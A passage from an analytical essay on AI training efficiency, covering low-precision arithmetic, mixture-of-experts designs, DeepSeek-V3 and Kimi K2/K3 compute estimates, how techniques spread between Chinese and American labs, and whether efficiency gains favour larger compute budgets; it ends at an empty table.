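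These coarser 8-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and in theory the H800 multiplies them twice as fast. But keeping them within the format's narrow range is difficult. The standard method multiplies a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor, which maps the largest entry to the largest value the format allows. A single outlier can then make other entries too small to represent accurately. If the largest entry is 1,000, the factor is 0.448, and an entry of 0.001 shrinks to about 0.0004 and rounds to zero.

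DeepSeek limited the damage from outliers by using many scaling factors. Each group of 128 activations (the model's intermediate values) has its own factor, as does each 128-by-128 block of weights, so an outlier affects only its own group or block. The H800 chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek's software moves each running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

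The router, the attention calculation, normalisation, and the first and last stages of the model stay at 16 or 32 bits instead of 8, because they are sensitive to rounding or take little compute. DeepSeek also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because training changes each weight by tiny amounts. If a weight of 1 could only move to 1.125, an update of 0.001 would be rounded away every time.

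To measure how much 8-bit training reduces quality, DeepSeek trained two models smaller than V3 on about a trillion tokens each, in both 8-bit and 16-bit versions. The loss differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. Even a real difference of that size would be small compared with a possible doubling of speed. Suppose the loss is 2.0, with a floor of 1.7, and the reducible part falls in proportion to C^(−0.155), where C is compute. A 0.25% higher loss is then equivalent to having about 10% less effective compute. DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit V3, so the measurement comes from models well below V3's size.

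Four-bit formats are much coarser. The common one can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. K3 uses 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, but only from fine-tuning (the stage after pre-training) onward, according to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch announcement for the model. K3 is fine-tuned with the rounding applied, so it learns to work despite it. The main benefit is a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The announcement doesn't compare K3's loss with that of a higher-precision version, and DeepSeek's reassuring result for 8 bits may not hold for 4.

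The speed gain from 4-bit arithmetic also requires chips with hardware for it. Elango and colleagues put the GB200's peak at 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, about ten times the 16-bit peak of an H100, though the GB200 is also larger and newer. Hopper-generation chips such as the H800 have no 4-bit hardware, so labs that depend on them cannot get this speed gain.

### Which predictions does each technique break?

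An example with invented figures shows where each saving appears. Suppose a capability requires 10²⁵ FLOP with a dense model in 16-bit arithmetic, on chips that sustain 350 trillion FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour. Suppose also that MoE has an efficiency multiplier of 2 and that 8-bit arithmetic makes the chips 1.5 times as fast with no loss of quality.

| Method | FLOP needed | Chip-hours | Cost |
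|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 10 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $15.9 million |
| MoE, 16-bit | 5 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 million | $7.9 million |
| Dense, 8-bit | 10 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 million | $10.6 million |
| MoE, 8-bit | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 million | $5.3 million |

MoE changes the absolute number of training FLOP needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a dense model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some capability, and a law covers models trained with more than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An MoE model that reaches the same capability with less than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the law. Switching the dense model to 8-bit arithmetic would leave it covered, because training would still take 10²⁵ FLOP. Low precision instead changes how many FLOP a lab gets from a given number of chips or dollars. An analyst who estimates training compute from the size of a cluster and the length of a run, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5, will underestimate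 it if the lab used 8-bit arithmetic and the analyst assumed 16-bit.

Comparisons between labs are less vulnerable, because they mislead only when one lab uses these techniques and the other doesn't.

In practice the separation isn't perfect. Communication between chips reduces the FLOP an MoE model gets from each chip-hour, and rounding errors may slightly reduce what a low-precision model gains from each FLOP.

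### DeepSeek-V3's compute and cost

V3's pre-training took 2.664 million H800 hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours, and fine-tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get a total cost of $5.576 million.

Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training by the chip-hours used gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak and about 17% of its 8-bit peak, so V3 was far from achieving the full theoretical benefit of low precision.

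A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion. Llama is dense, and Meta trained it in 16-bit arithmetic on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as V3. It needed about ten times as many FLOP as V3 and, as Willison pointed out, eleven times as many GPU-hours. Nearly all of V3's savings in chip time therefore came from doing less arithmetic. Each of DeepSeek's chips did little more arithmetic per hour than Meta's, even with 8-bit numbers. MoE's communication over the H800's restricted links probably offset most of the speedup from lower precision. Without that speedup, V3's training would probably have been slower per FLOP than Llama's.

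DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In the larger of its two tests of 8-bit training, for example, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, on a trillion tokens. It did this twice, once in 8-bit and once in higher precision. Each run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the two together used roughly 8% as much compute as V3's pre-training.

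The figure also excludes the cost of separately training the R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from during fine-tuning. It leaves out salaries, the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1, and the compute for serving users. Because DeepSeek priced its chips as if it had rented them by the hour, the figure doesn't show what a company would have to spend to own such a cluster. It is reasonable to compare the figure with the cost of another lab's final training run, but it is a poor guide to the total budget a lab would need to become able to build V3.

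### Cheaper attention

V3 also saves on attention, mostly when the model is running rather than being trained. When generating text, a model stores keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and reading it is often slower than the arithmetic. V3's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers and reconstructs them when needed. The list has 576 numbers per layer, so 61 layers at two bytes per number take 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama.

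Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table in each attention unit, 128 by 128 in K3. The unit blends every new token into its table. Old entries fade, and before writing a new entry the unit erases what it had stored under a similar key. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, but the table can't reliably return an exact detail from far back, so K3 combines linear attention with latent attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 linear layers and 24 latent-attention layers in the released model. At a million tokens, this mixture needs about 28 gigabytes of cache, whereas latent attention in all 93 layers would need 107. On texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mixture takes more memory because the fixed tables occupy their full space from the start.

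Cheaper attention saves little in ordinary pre-training, where texts are short. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, comparing tokens with each other takes roughly a tenth of the compute. The long-text stages took only 4% of the total chip time. Cheaper attention matters more for training reasoning models, which generate long answers during reinforcement learning.

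### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

K2, released in July 2025, closely follows V3's design but has 384 experts per layer instead of 256. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than for V3.

Moonshot also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. K2's optimizer, Muon, treats each matrix of weights as a unit and evens out the change so that a few directions don't dominate. Moonshot reports that Muon substantially outperforms AdamW with the same model size, data and compute, which makes it another gain in capability per FLOP. But Muon was unstable in larger models. In a test with 9 billion active parameters, some attention scores rose above 1,000,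 which can destabilize training. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score exceeds 100, and K2 then trained without any sudden jumps in loss.

Better data also contributed. Moonshot used a language model to rewrite factual texts in different styles. An early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% when trained ten times on the original text.

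K2 used slightly less pre-training compute than V3 but scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 38.8% for DeepSeek's updated V3 from March 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, K2 scored 75.1% and the updated V3 scored 68.4%. Moonshot ran this comparison itself, and much of the difference on software probably comes from fine-tuning aimed at such tasks. Still, anyone who used V3 to predict what a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could do would, within months, have badly underestimated K2's programming ability.

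K3 followed in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report, attributes "an approximately 2.5x improvement in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2" to the new attention, the expert design, connections that let later layers draw directly on earlier ones, and improved training and data. The ratio of total experts to those used per token can explain little of this gain by itself, since it rose only from 48 in K2 to 56 in K3.

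Neither the report's abstract nor the launch announcement explains how Moonshot measured the 2.5x. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) interprets it as model improvement for a given amount of compute, which would make it an efficiency multiplier. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, attributes part of it to training infrastructure, such as better balancing of work between chips. If so, part of the 2.5x is a gain in FLOP per chip-hour, and capability per FLOP rose by less than 2.5x. Even if the whole 2.5x were a gain in capability per FLOP, it came over the year between the two models and would be slightly below the threefold annual progress Epoch AI estimates for the whole field.

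According to 华尔街见闻, Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training tokens, chip type or GPU-hours, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute with the usual formula. But K3's active parameter count implies 3.2 times as many FLOP per token as K2. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3's training took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, and its effective compute was eight times K2's. More of that increase would come from extra compute than from better methods.

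## Do published efficiency techniques reach better-resourced labs?

Part of Kimi K3's design came from Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia announced LatentMoE, which compresses each token before sending it to the experts, in the December 2025 white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* and published the full study in January 2026. Moonshot released K3 that July with a version it calls Stable LatentMoE. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka considers this essentially the same as the version in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He says it is the only new component in K3 compared with Kimi Linear, a much smaller model that Moonshot released in 2025.

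Nvidia had itself built on DeepSeek's work. Elango and colleagues ran their small-scale tests of LatentMoE on the architecture of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and in larger models they used DeepSeek's adjustable biases to balance the experts. An American company with plenty of chips had therefore improved a Chinese lab's design, which another Chinese lab then adopted. For compute to keep predicting how labs rank in capability, the labs with the most compute also have to adopt techniques from compute-constrained labs, which is harder to observe.

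### Where the techniques began

Google did most of the early work on mixture-of-experts language models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, traces the sparse design to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, to GShard in 2020 and to the Switch Transformer in 2021. GShard was a translation model with 600 billion parameters, and the largest Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3.

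DeepSeek published its own contribution, DeepSeekMoE, in January 2024. It split the experts into more, smaller ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from, and added shared experts. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 among the models that adopted the smaller experts.

Low-precision training has a similar history. In 2022, researchers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed the 8-bit format that DeepSeek later used for V3. DeepSeek added finer scaling factors and showed that the method worked in a very large model. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one upcoming token at each position, a technique that Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta had published in 2024.

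Compute-constrained labs have therefore refined and scaled up many ideas that began in better-resourced labs. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, says scarcity made the company concentrate on efficiency: "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Scarcity may well explain why Moonshot looked so hard for savings, but it can't explain LatentMoE, which came from the chipmaker Nvidia.

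### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods in American models

Reports on American models sometimes name the source of a technique, which is much better evidence that the technique spread than a similar design is. The table gives the date a Chinese lab published each technique, or first used it in a published model, and the date an American developer described a model that uses it.

| Technique | Chinese publication | American model | Months between | Evidence |
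|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert design and balancing | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Inkling, July 2026 | 19 | Credited adoption |
| Multi-token prediction | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Nemotron 3, December 2025 | 12 | Credited, jointly with Meta's earlier work |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Nemotron 3, December 2025 | 22 | Credited adoption |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | 28 | Credited adoption, with changes |
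| Muon in large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 | Same method, source uncertain |
| 8-bit training | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | – | Independent route from the chip makers |

The clearest case is Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The lab states that Inkling's expert design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Like V3, Inkling has 256 routed experts per layer and balances them with the same kind of bias, but it uses six of them per token instead of eight and has two shared experts instead of one. It has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek had worked out the design on 2,048 export-compliant chips.

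Nvidia, which has more chips than DeepSeek, took the published method of multi-token prediction and made it work better than it did in DeepSeek's own model. In Nvidia's test on a model with 8 billion active parameters, the technique raised benchmark scores by about 2.4% on average. It also speeds up text generation, because the model can guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses in one pass. Nvidia changed how the model learns to make these guesses, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the resulting model gained an average of 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1.

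GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is DeepSeek's method for the reinforcement learning stage. The model answers the same problem several times, and training compares each answer with the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here R_i is the reward for answer i. Training makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, A_i is about +1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Older methods needed a second model to estimate how well an answer should score, and GRPO saves the compute needed to run it. Nvidia uses GRPO for Nemotron 3. Microsoft used a version for its first in-house reasoning model that it modified to automatically keep the variety of the model's answers near a target.

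The report on that model, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, also describes techniques that Microsoft tested and decided not to use. Microsoft compared DeepSeek's balancing biases with the older penalty from Google's GShard. The two performed about equally well once the software measured balance over a whole batch of training data, so Microsoft used Google's. Microsoft also compared the common layout, which resembles V3's and has experts, including a shared one, in every layer, with its own, which alternates expert layers with dense layers. The common layout was about 3% more efficient per FLOP, but Microsoft chose its own because it reached the same quality in 18% less training time on Microsoft's hardware.

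Microsoft did adopt some smaller techniques from the Chinese labs. It cites DeepSeek and Moonshot for making the first layer dense, and it sized the model's experts to fit DeepEP, DeepSeek's free software for moving data between experts. But its 8-bit recipe comes from the chip makers' research, and it trained with AdamW, not Muon. A published technique can reach a well-resourced lab without affecting its models, because the lab already has something as good or because the technique doesn't suit its chips. This doesn't weaken the argument that compute predicts how labs rank, which only requires the leading labs to have an equivalent technique.

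Muon is harder to classify because Arcee and Thinking Machines, which both used it, could have learned from either Moonshot or Muon's American originators. In February 2025, Moonshot published the adjustments that made Muon work in large models, including control over the size of each parameter's changes, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. Arcee, an American start-up, used Muon to train the 400-billion-parameter model described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Raschka reports in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* that Thinking Machines used it for Inkling's large matrices.

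The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) relates the models to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and describes a mixture of experts, with 128 experts per layer in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. To shrink the attention cache, the models use grouped-query attention, an older method, instead of DeepSeek's latent attention. Apart from the mixture of experts itself, which Google had developed years earlier, little in this design suggests DeepSeek's influence.

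Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the company's first generation of mixture-of-experts models. Like DeepSeek's models, it has a shared expert. Llama 4 came out little more than three months after DeepSeek-V3, so Meta had probably settled on the design before V3 appeared. DeepSeekMoE was more than a year old when Llama 4 came out and could have influenced Meta, but the similar design alone doesn't show that it did.

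### Closed models

The companies with the most capable models say the least about how they build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models without releasing the parameters, and a customer who sees only a model's answers can't tell how many experts it has or which optimizer trained it. The credited cases therefore come from Nvidia, Microsoft and Thinking Machines, none of which has the leading model. Thinking Machines says its Inkling model is not the strongest available. Still, Nvidia and Microsoft used DeepSeek's ideas despite having access to plenty of chips.

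Some evidence suggests that leading labs had similar methods before DeepSeek published its own. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, ten months before DeepSeek released V3. The journalist Lovely spoke to researchers at leading American AI companies shortly after R1's release. One told him that DeepSeek's results were within the range expected from normal algorithmic progress, and another said nothing about them was unexpected.

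These remarks are only modest evidence. They came from employees of DeepSeek's competitors, who had a reason to seem unimpressed, though Lovely notes that none of them worked in customer-facing roles. They also concern the size of DeepSeek's gains, and a lab can expect costs to fall by that much without having found the method a rival used.

Leading labs probably don't ignore free research that could save them money, though. Epoch AI notes that they still follow the academic literature, and testing a published idea on small models takes little compute compared with a full training run. For closed models, this is an inference from incentives, and it is stronger evidence that the labs know about published techniques than that they use them.

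### How quickly labs copy

The best-documented cases of fast copying run in the other direction, with followers copying leaders. Google DeepMind presented the results of its protein model, AlphaFold 2, at the end of 2020. Seven months later, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington nearly matched it with a system called RoseTTAFold. Baker's group had only a limited description of DeepMind's method to work from, because DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021, when RoseTTAFold also appeared in print.

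Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method, yet DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI suggests that other labs can copy a breakthrough faster just from knowing it is possible, because they then know where to put their effort.

Copying a published method should be quicker still, since the lab doesn't have to reconstruct it. The gaps of 12 to 28 months in the table are upper limits on the time these labs needed, because they run to the release of a particular model rather than to the day engineers first tried the technique. Microsoft's 28-month gap for GRPO mostly reflects when it began to build reasoning models. LatentMoE may be a better guide to the normal pace. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) names MAI-Thinking-1 and K3 as adopters, and they came out six and seven months after Nvidia's announcement.

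Even the longer delays for V3's methods would not let a follower overcome a tenfold compute gap. Under the generous delay model, if efficiency triples each year, a 19-month head start is equivalent to having about 5.7 times as much compute. That is enough to overtake only a leader with a smaller advantage, such as three times the follower's compute.

A lab with more chips can also shorten the part of the delay spent on training. Microsoft pre-trained the base of MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips, which ran at about 20% of their 16-bit peak. At that rate, the roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training would take about 18 days. DeepSeek took 54 days to pre-train V3 with about half as many FLOP. Training a model takes longer than pre-training alone, however. Some of Microsoft's data dated from March 2026 and the model came out in June, which fits Epoch AI's assumption that a new model takes about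 three months to train.

Engineering may cause more delay than training. Microsoft adopted the published LatentMoE technique in the fourth generation of its design, and also increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 512. This generation needed about 1.2 times fewer FLOP than the third to reach the same quality. But at first Microsoft achieved only about 16% of its chips' peak speed, down from 22%. Microsoft had to do much of the work of making the new design efficient, and rewriting software raised the share to 20%. The remaining gain was only about 1.1 times per chip-hour, though Microsoft had also doubled the number of chips, which makes high utilisation harder.

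A lab also has to notice a technique before it can copy it. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka) surveys designs from 2025 but starts with DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, because V3 gained widespread attention and adoption only after R1 came out. That delayed outsiders by about a month. A method from a less famous lab could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Who gains from publication?

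Open-weight models give competitors more than a written report does, because anyone who downloads one can inspect its structure, including details that its makers barely mention. For example, Raschka used Inkling's configuration files to find how far back its global attention layers explicitly encode the relative positions of tokens, which he says is easy to miss in the release post. A reader commenting on Lovely's article wrote that releasing a model's weights necessarily gives away its main architectural secrets.

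Competitors can learn only some of a lab's techniques from the weights it releases. Inkling's weights show that every layer has four small convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring tokens, but Raschka points out that the release includes no test of whether they help, so a competitor would have to run that test itself. Weights also don't show which texts a lab selected for training or how it prepared them. Microsoft left the full list of its datasets out of its otherwise detailed report, partly for competitive reasons. Improvements in architecture therefore spread more easily than improvements in data, so a constrained lab with unusually good data could keep that advantage longer than it could keep one in architecture.

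Leading labs gain because they can read the constrained labs' work while hiding their own. How much this adds to their lead in compute depends on how long their secrets last, which outsiders don't know. Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and o1 shows that even a secret method may stay exclusive for only a few months.

Constrained labs also gain from publication because they learn from one another, as they did with DeepSeek's smaller experts. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 24 of its 93 layers. In those layers, according to Raschka, each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of all the text before it. Publication can therefore help constrained labs keep pace as a group, while preventing any one of them from getting far ahead.

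Some published methods mainly help labs with the newest chips. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix arithmetic in 4-bit numbers, and released the recipe. In an earlier comparison on a model with 8 billion active parameters, 4-bit training raised the loss by less than 0.6% compared with 16-bit. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, a GB300 chip's peak 4-bit speed is three times its peak 8-bit speed. Hopper-generation chips lack 4-bit hardware, so a lab with only those chips gains no speed from the recipe, but DeepSeek's methods run on both older and newer chips. Export controls therefore make the exchange of methods uneven even when both sides publish everything.

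### What if constrained labs stop publishing?

Chinese labs have moved in different directions on openness. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Moonshot released the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro, but not the details needed to calculate K3's training compute.

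Commercial pressure could make labs more secretive. MiniMax and Zhipu AI listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Gordon reports that Moonshot is preparing to do the same. Investors may ask why a company gives its methods to competitors. But free models have won these companies users abroad, including American firms such as DoorDash, so secrecy would also hurt them commercially.

If all the constrained labs stopped publishing, leaders would lose a free source of ideas and have to rely more on their own research. The constrained labs would also lose access to each other's work, and each has less compute than the leaders to replace it. Moonshot's K3, for example, combines latent attention and small experts from DeepSeek with a compression method from Nvidia. Had none of these been published, Moonshot would have had to discover them itself or do without them.

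A single lab would do better to stop publishing while the others continued, since it could use their discoveries and hide its own. Leading American labs are already in roughly this position. But secrecy alone would not put a compute-constrained lab ahead. Suppose a leader has three times the constrained lab's compute, both keep their discoveries private for a year, and the leader's own discoveries improve its efficiency by a factor of 1.7 in that time. To match the leader, the constrained lab would have to improve its efficiency more than fivefold through its own discoveries, while Epoch AI's best estimate for the entire field is threefold a year.

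## Do efficiency techniques help large compute budgets more than small ones?

Two labs that adopt the same technique may not gain equally from it. Some techniques save proportionally more compute in large training runs, and others save proportionally more in small ones. If most techniques help large runs more, sharing them widens the gap between labs. A compute-constrained lab narrows the gap if most techniques help small runs more, even when it publishes all of its own.

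Suppose a technique's efficiency multiplier is k × C^s, where C is training compute and k and s are constants. Then

effective compute = k × C^s × C = k × C^(1+s)

and a lab with ten times its rival's compute has 10^(1+s) times its rival's effective compute. The last column below applies the scaling law in which reducible loss is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.155.

| s | Change in multiplier when compute rises tenfold | Effective gap | Leader's reducible loss compared with follower's |
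|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +26% | 12.6× | 32.5% lower |
| 0 | none | 10× | 30.0% lower |
| −0.1 | −21% | 7.9× | 27.5% lower |

A shared technique could reverse the ranking only if s were below −1. Larger runs would then produce worse models than smaller ones, and a lab with plenty of compute would drop the technique. So s affects how far ahead the leader is, and how large a private efficiency advantage a follower needs to overtake it, but not who leads. Even with an s of only 0.1 each, five techniques whose gains multiplied would turn a tenfold compute gap into a 32-fold gap in effective compute.

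### From LSTMs to transformers

The most direct measurements come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team tried to find the innovations responsible, starting with ablations. These experiments swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

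Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9x gain, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separately measured gains. Even with allowances for MoE, better data and better tokenization, the total stayed below 100x.

The team then tested whether the gains grow with scale by training models of three designs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The oldest design was the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The other two were a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer with four later improvements removed.

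| Design | Reducible loss is proportional to | Reduction from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | C^(−0.067) | 14% |
| Retro transformer | C^(−0.089) | 19% |
| Modern transformer | C^(−0.093) | 19% |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29x at a loss of 2.5. The exponents, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, imply an s of about 0.39 (0.093 / 0.067 − 1). Two LSTM labs would need budgets that differ about 24-fold to match two transformer labs whose compute differs tenfold.

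The second scale-dependent change corrected advice that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave in 2020, which was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The error in the older advice grows with the compute budget, so correcting it helps labs with larger budgets more. The gain is 3.7x for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7x for one of 10²³, according to the MIT team's formula.

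At the 2023 budget the team used, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012, with the two scale-dependent changes contributing 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of the paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. A lab whose compute doesn't grow may therefore get much less than the threefold annual progress often assumed for the field.

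These totals depend on an extrapolation that Epoch AI, commenting on the earlier version, calls heroic because it extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments and more than six beyond the LSTM runs. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also worked far more on scaling transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference.

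Even if the result is right, it mostly explains the past. Every leading lab now uses transformers and knows about the Chinchilla correction, so neither will widen today's gaps further. The later improvements that separate the modern transformer from the retro one imply an s of only about 0.04, which would turn a tenfold gap into an elevenfold one.

### Tests of newer techniques

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, it estimates gains of 20–50x for the transformer and 7–11x for MoE, both of which it classes as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent techniques, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, give gains of about 1.7x each. By these estimates, the innovations with the largest gains help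 large compute budgets most. However, the upper estimate for MoE is weakly supported, because it comes from comparing the GPU-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in much besides MoE.

They also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. A figure above 1 means the technique reached the baseline's loss with less compute.

| Technique | Predicted type | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
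|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored keys and values) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

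Sanderson and colleagues consider these results consistent with their categories. The two compute-dependent techniques improved with model size, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent techniques lost much of their benefit in the larger model. If the larger model used about twice as much compute, the combined gain has an s of roughly −0.8, which would shrink a tenfold gap to less than twofold.

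Two model sizes are too few to support such an extrapolation, and both are thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, while fully training the larger model takes about 600,000. The figure of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model looks inconsistent with the paper's definition. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so the figure should be above 1. The experiments did not include MoE, the technique that matters most for comparing today's labs.

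### MoE gains may grow, while data gains may shrink

The MIT team treated the gain from MoE as a constant 2x. Forethought argues that this is too low and cites two studies of how MoE scales. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7x over dense models at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20x at 10²⁰. Their estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

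Sanderson and colleagues suggest that MoE helps small models less because choosing experts adds overhead and each expert has little capacity to specialise. If MoE gives a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and s is 0.1, it would give 11x to a lab training with 10²⁴ FLOP and 14x to one training with 10²⁵. In that case, DeepSeek's refinements to MoE would help its larger competitors more than they help DeepSeek.

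Better data may work the other way. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which researchers combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, well short of the factor of 44 expected from multiplying the two gains.

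The researchers suspect that data quality matters less for large models, because they can learn from almost anything, while a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, another study that Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. If so, constrained labs gain more from filtering than leading labs do.

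But the podcast's experiment did not test this at large scale, and it excluded synthetic data and newly collected human data. It also probably understated the value of newer model designs, because many of them prevent large training runs from failing, which helps little in runs small enough to succeed without them.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to judge. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce what worked, so the method may achieve little in models below a certain size. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, but knows of no study that measures them across compute budgets, as studies have done for pre-training.

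None of this evidence makes an s below −1 plausible for frontier models or establishes whether sharing today's techniques widens or narrows the gap between labs.

### How a correct ranking can matter less

Diminishing returns shrink the value of a compute lead even if it stays tenfold, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. They use the scaling law

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective compute. The table applies it to two labs that always differ tenfold in compute and share every efficiency gain. Each row represents a further hundredfold rise in effective compute for both. The last column uses another of their formulas, which gives the average number of tokens of ordinary text that an ideal judge would need to identify the better model with a 5% chance of error. It works out to about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss.

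| Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
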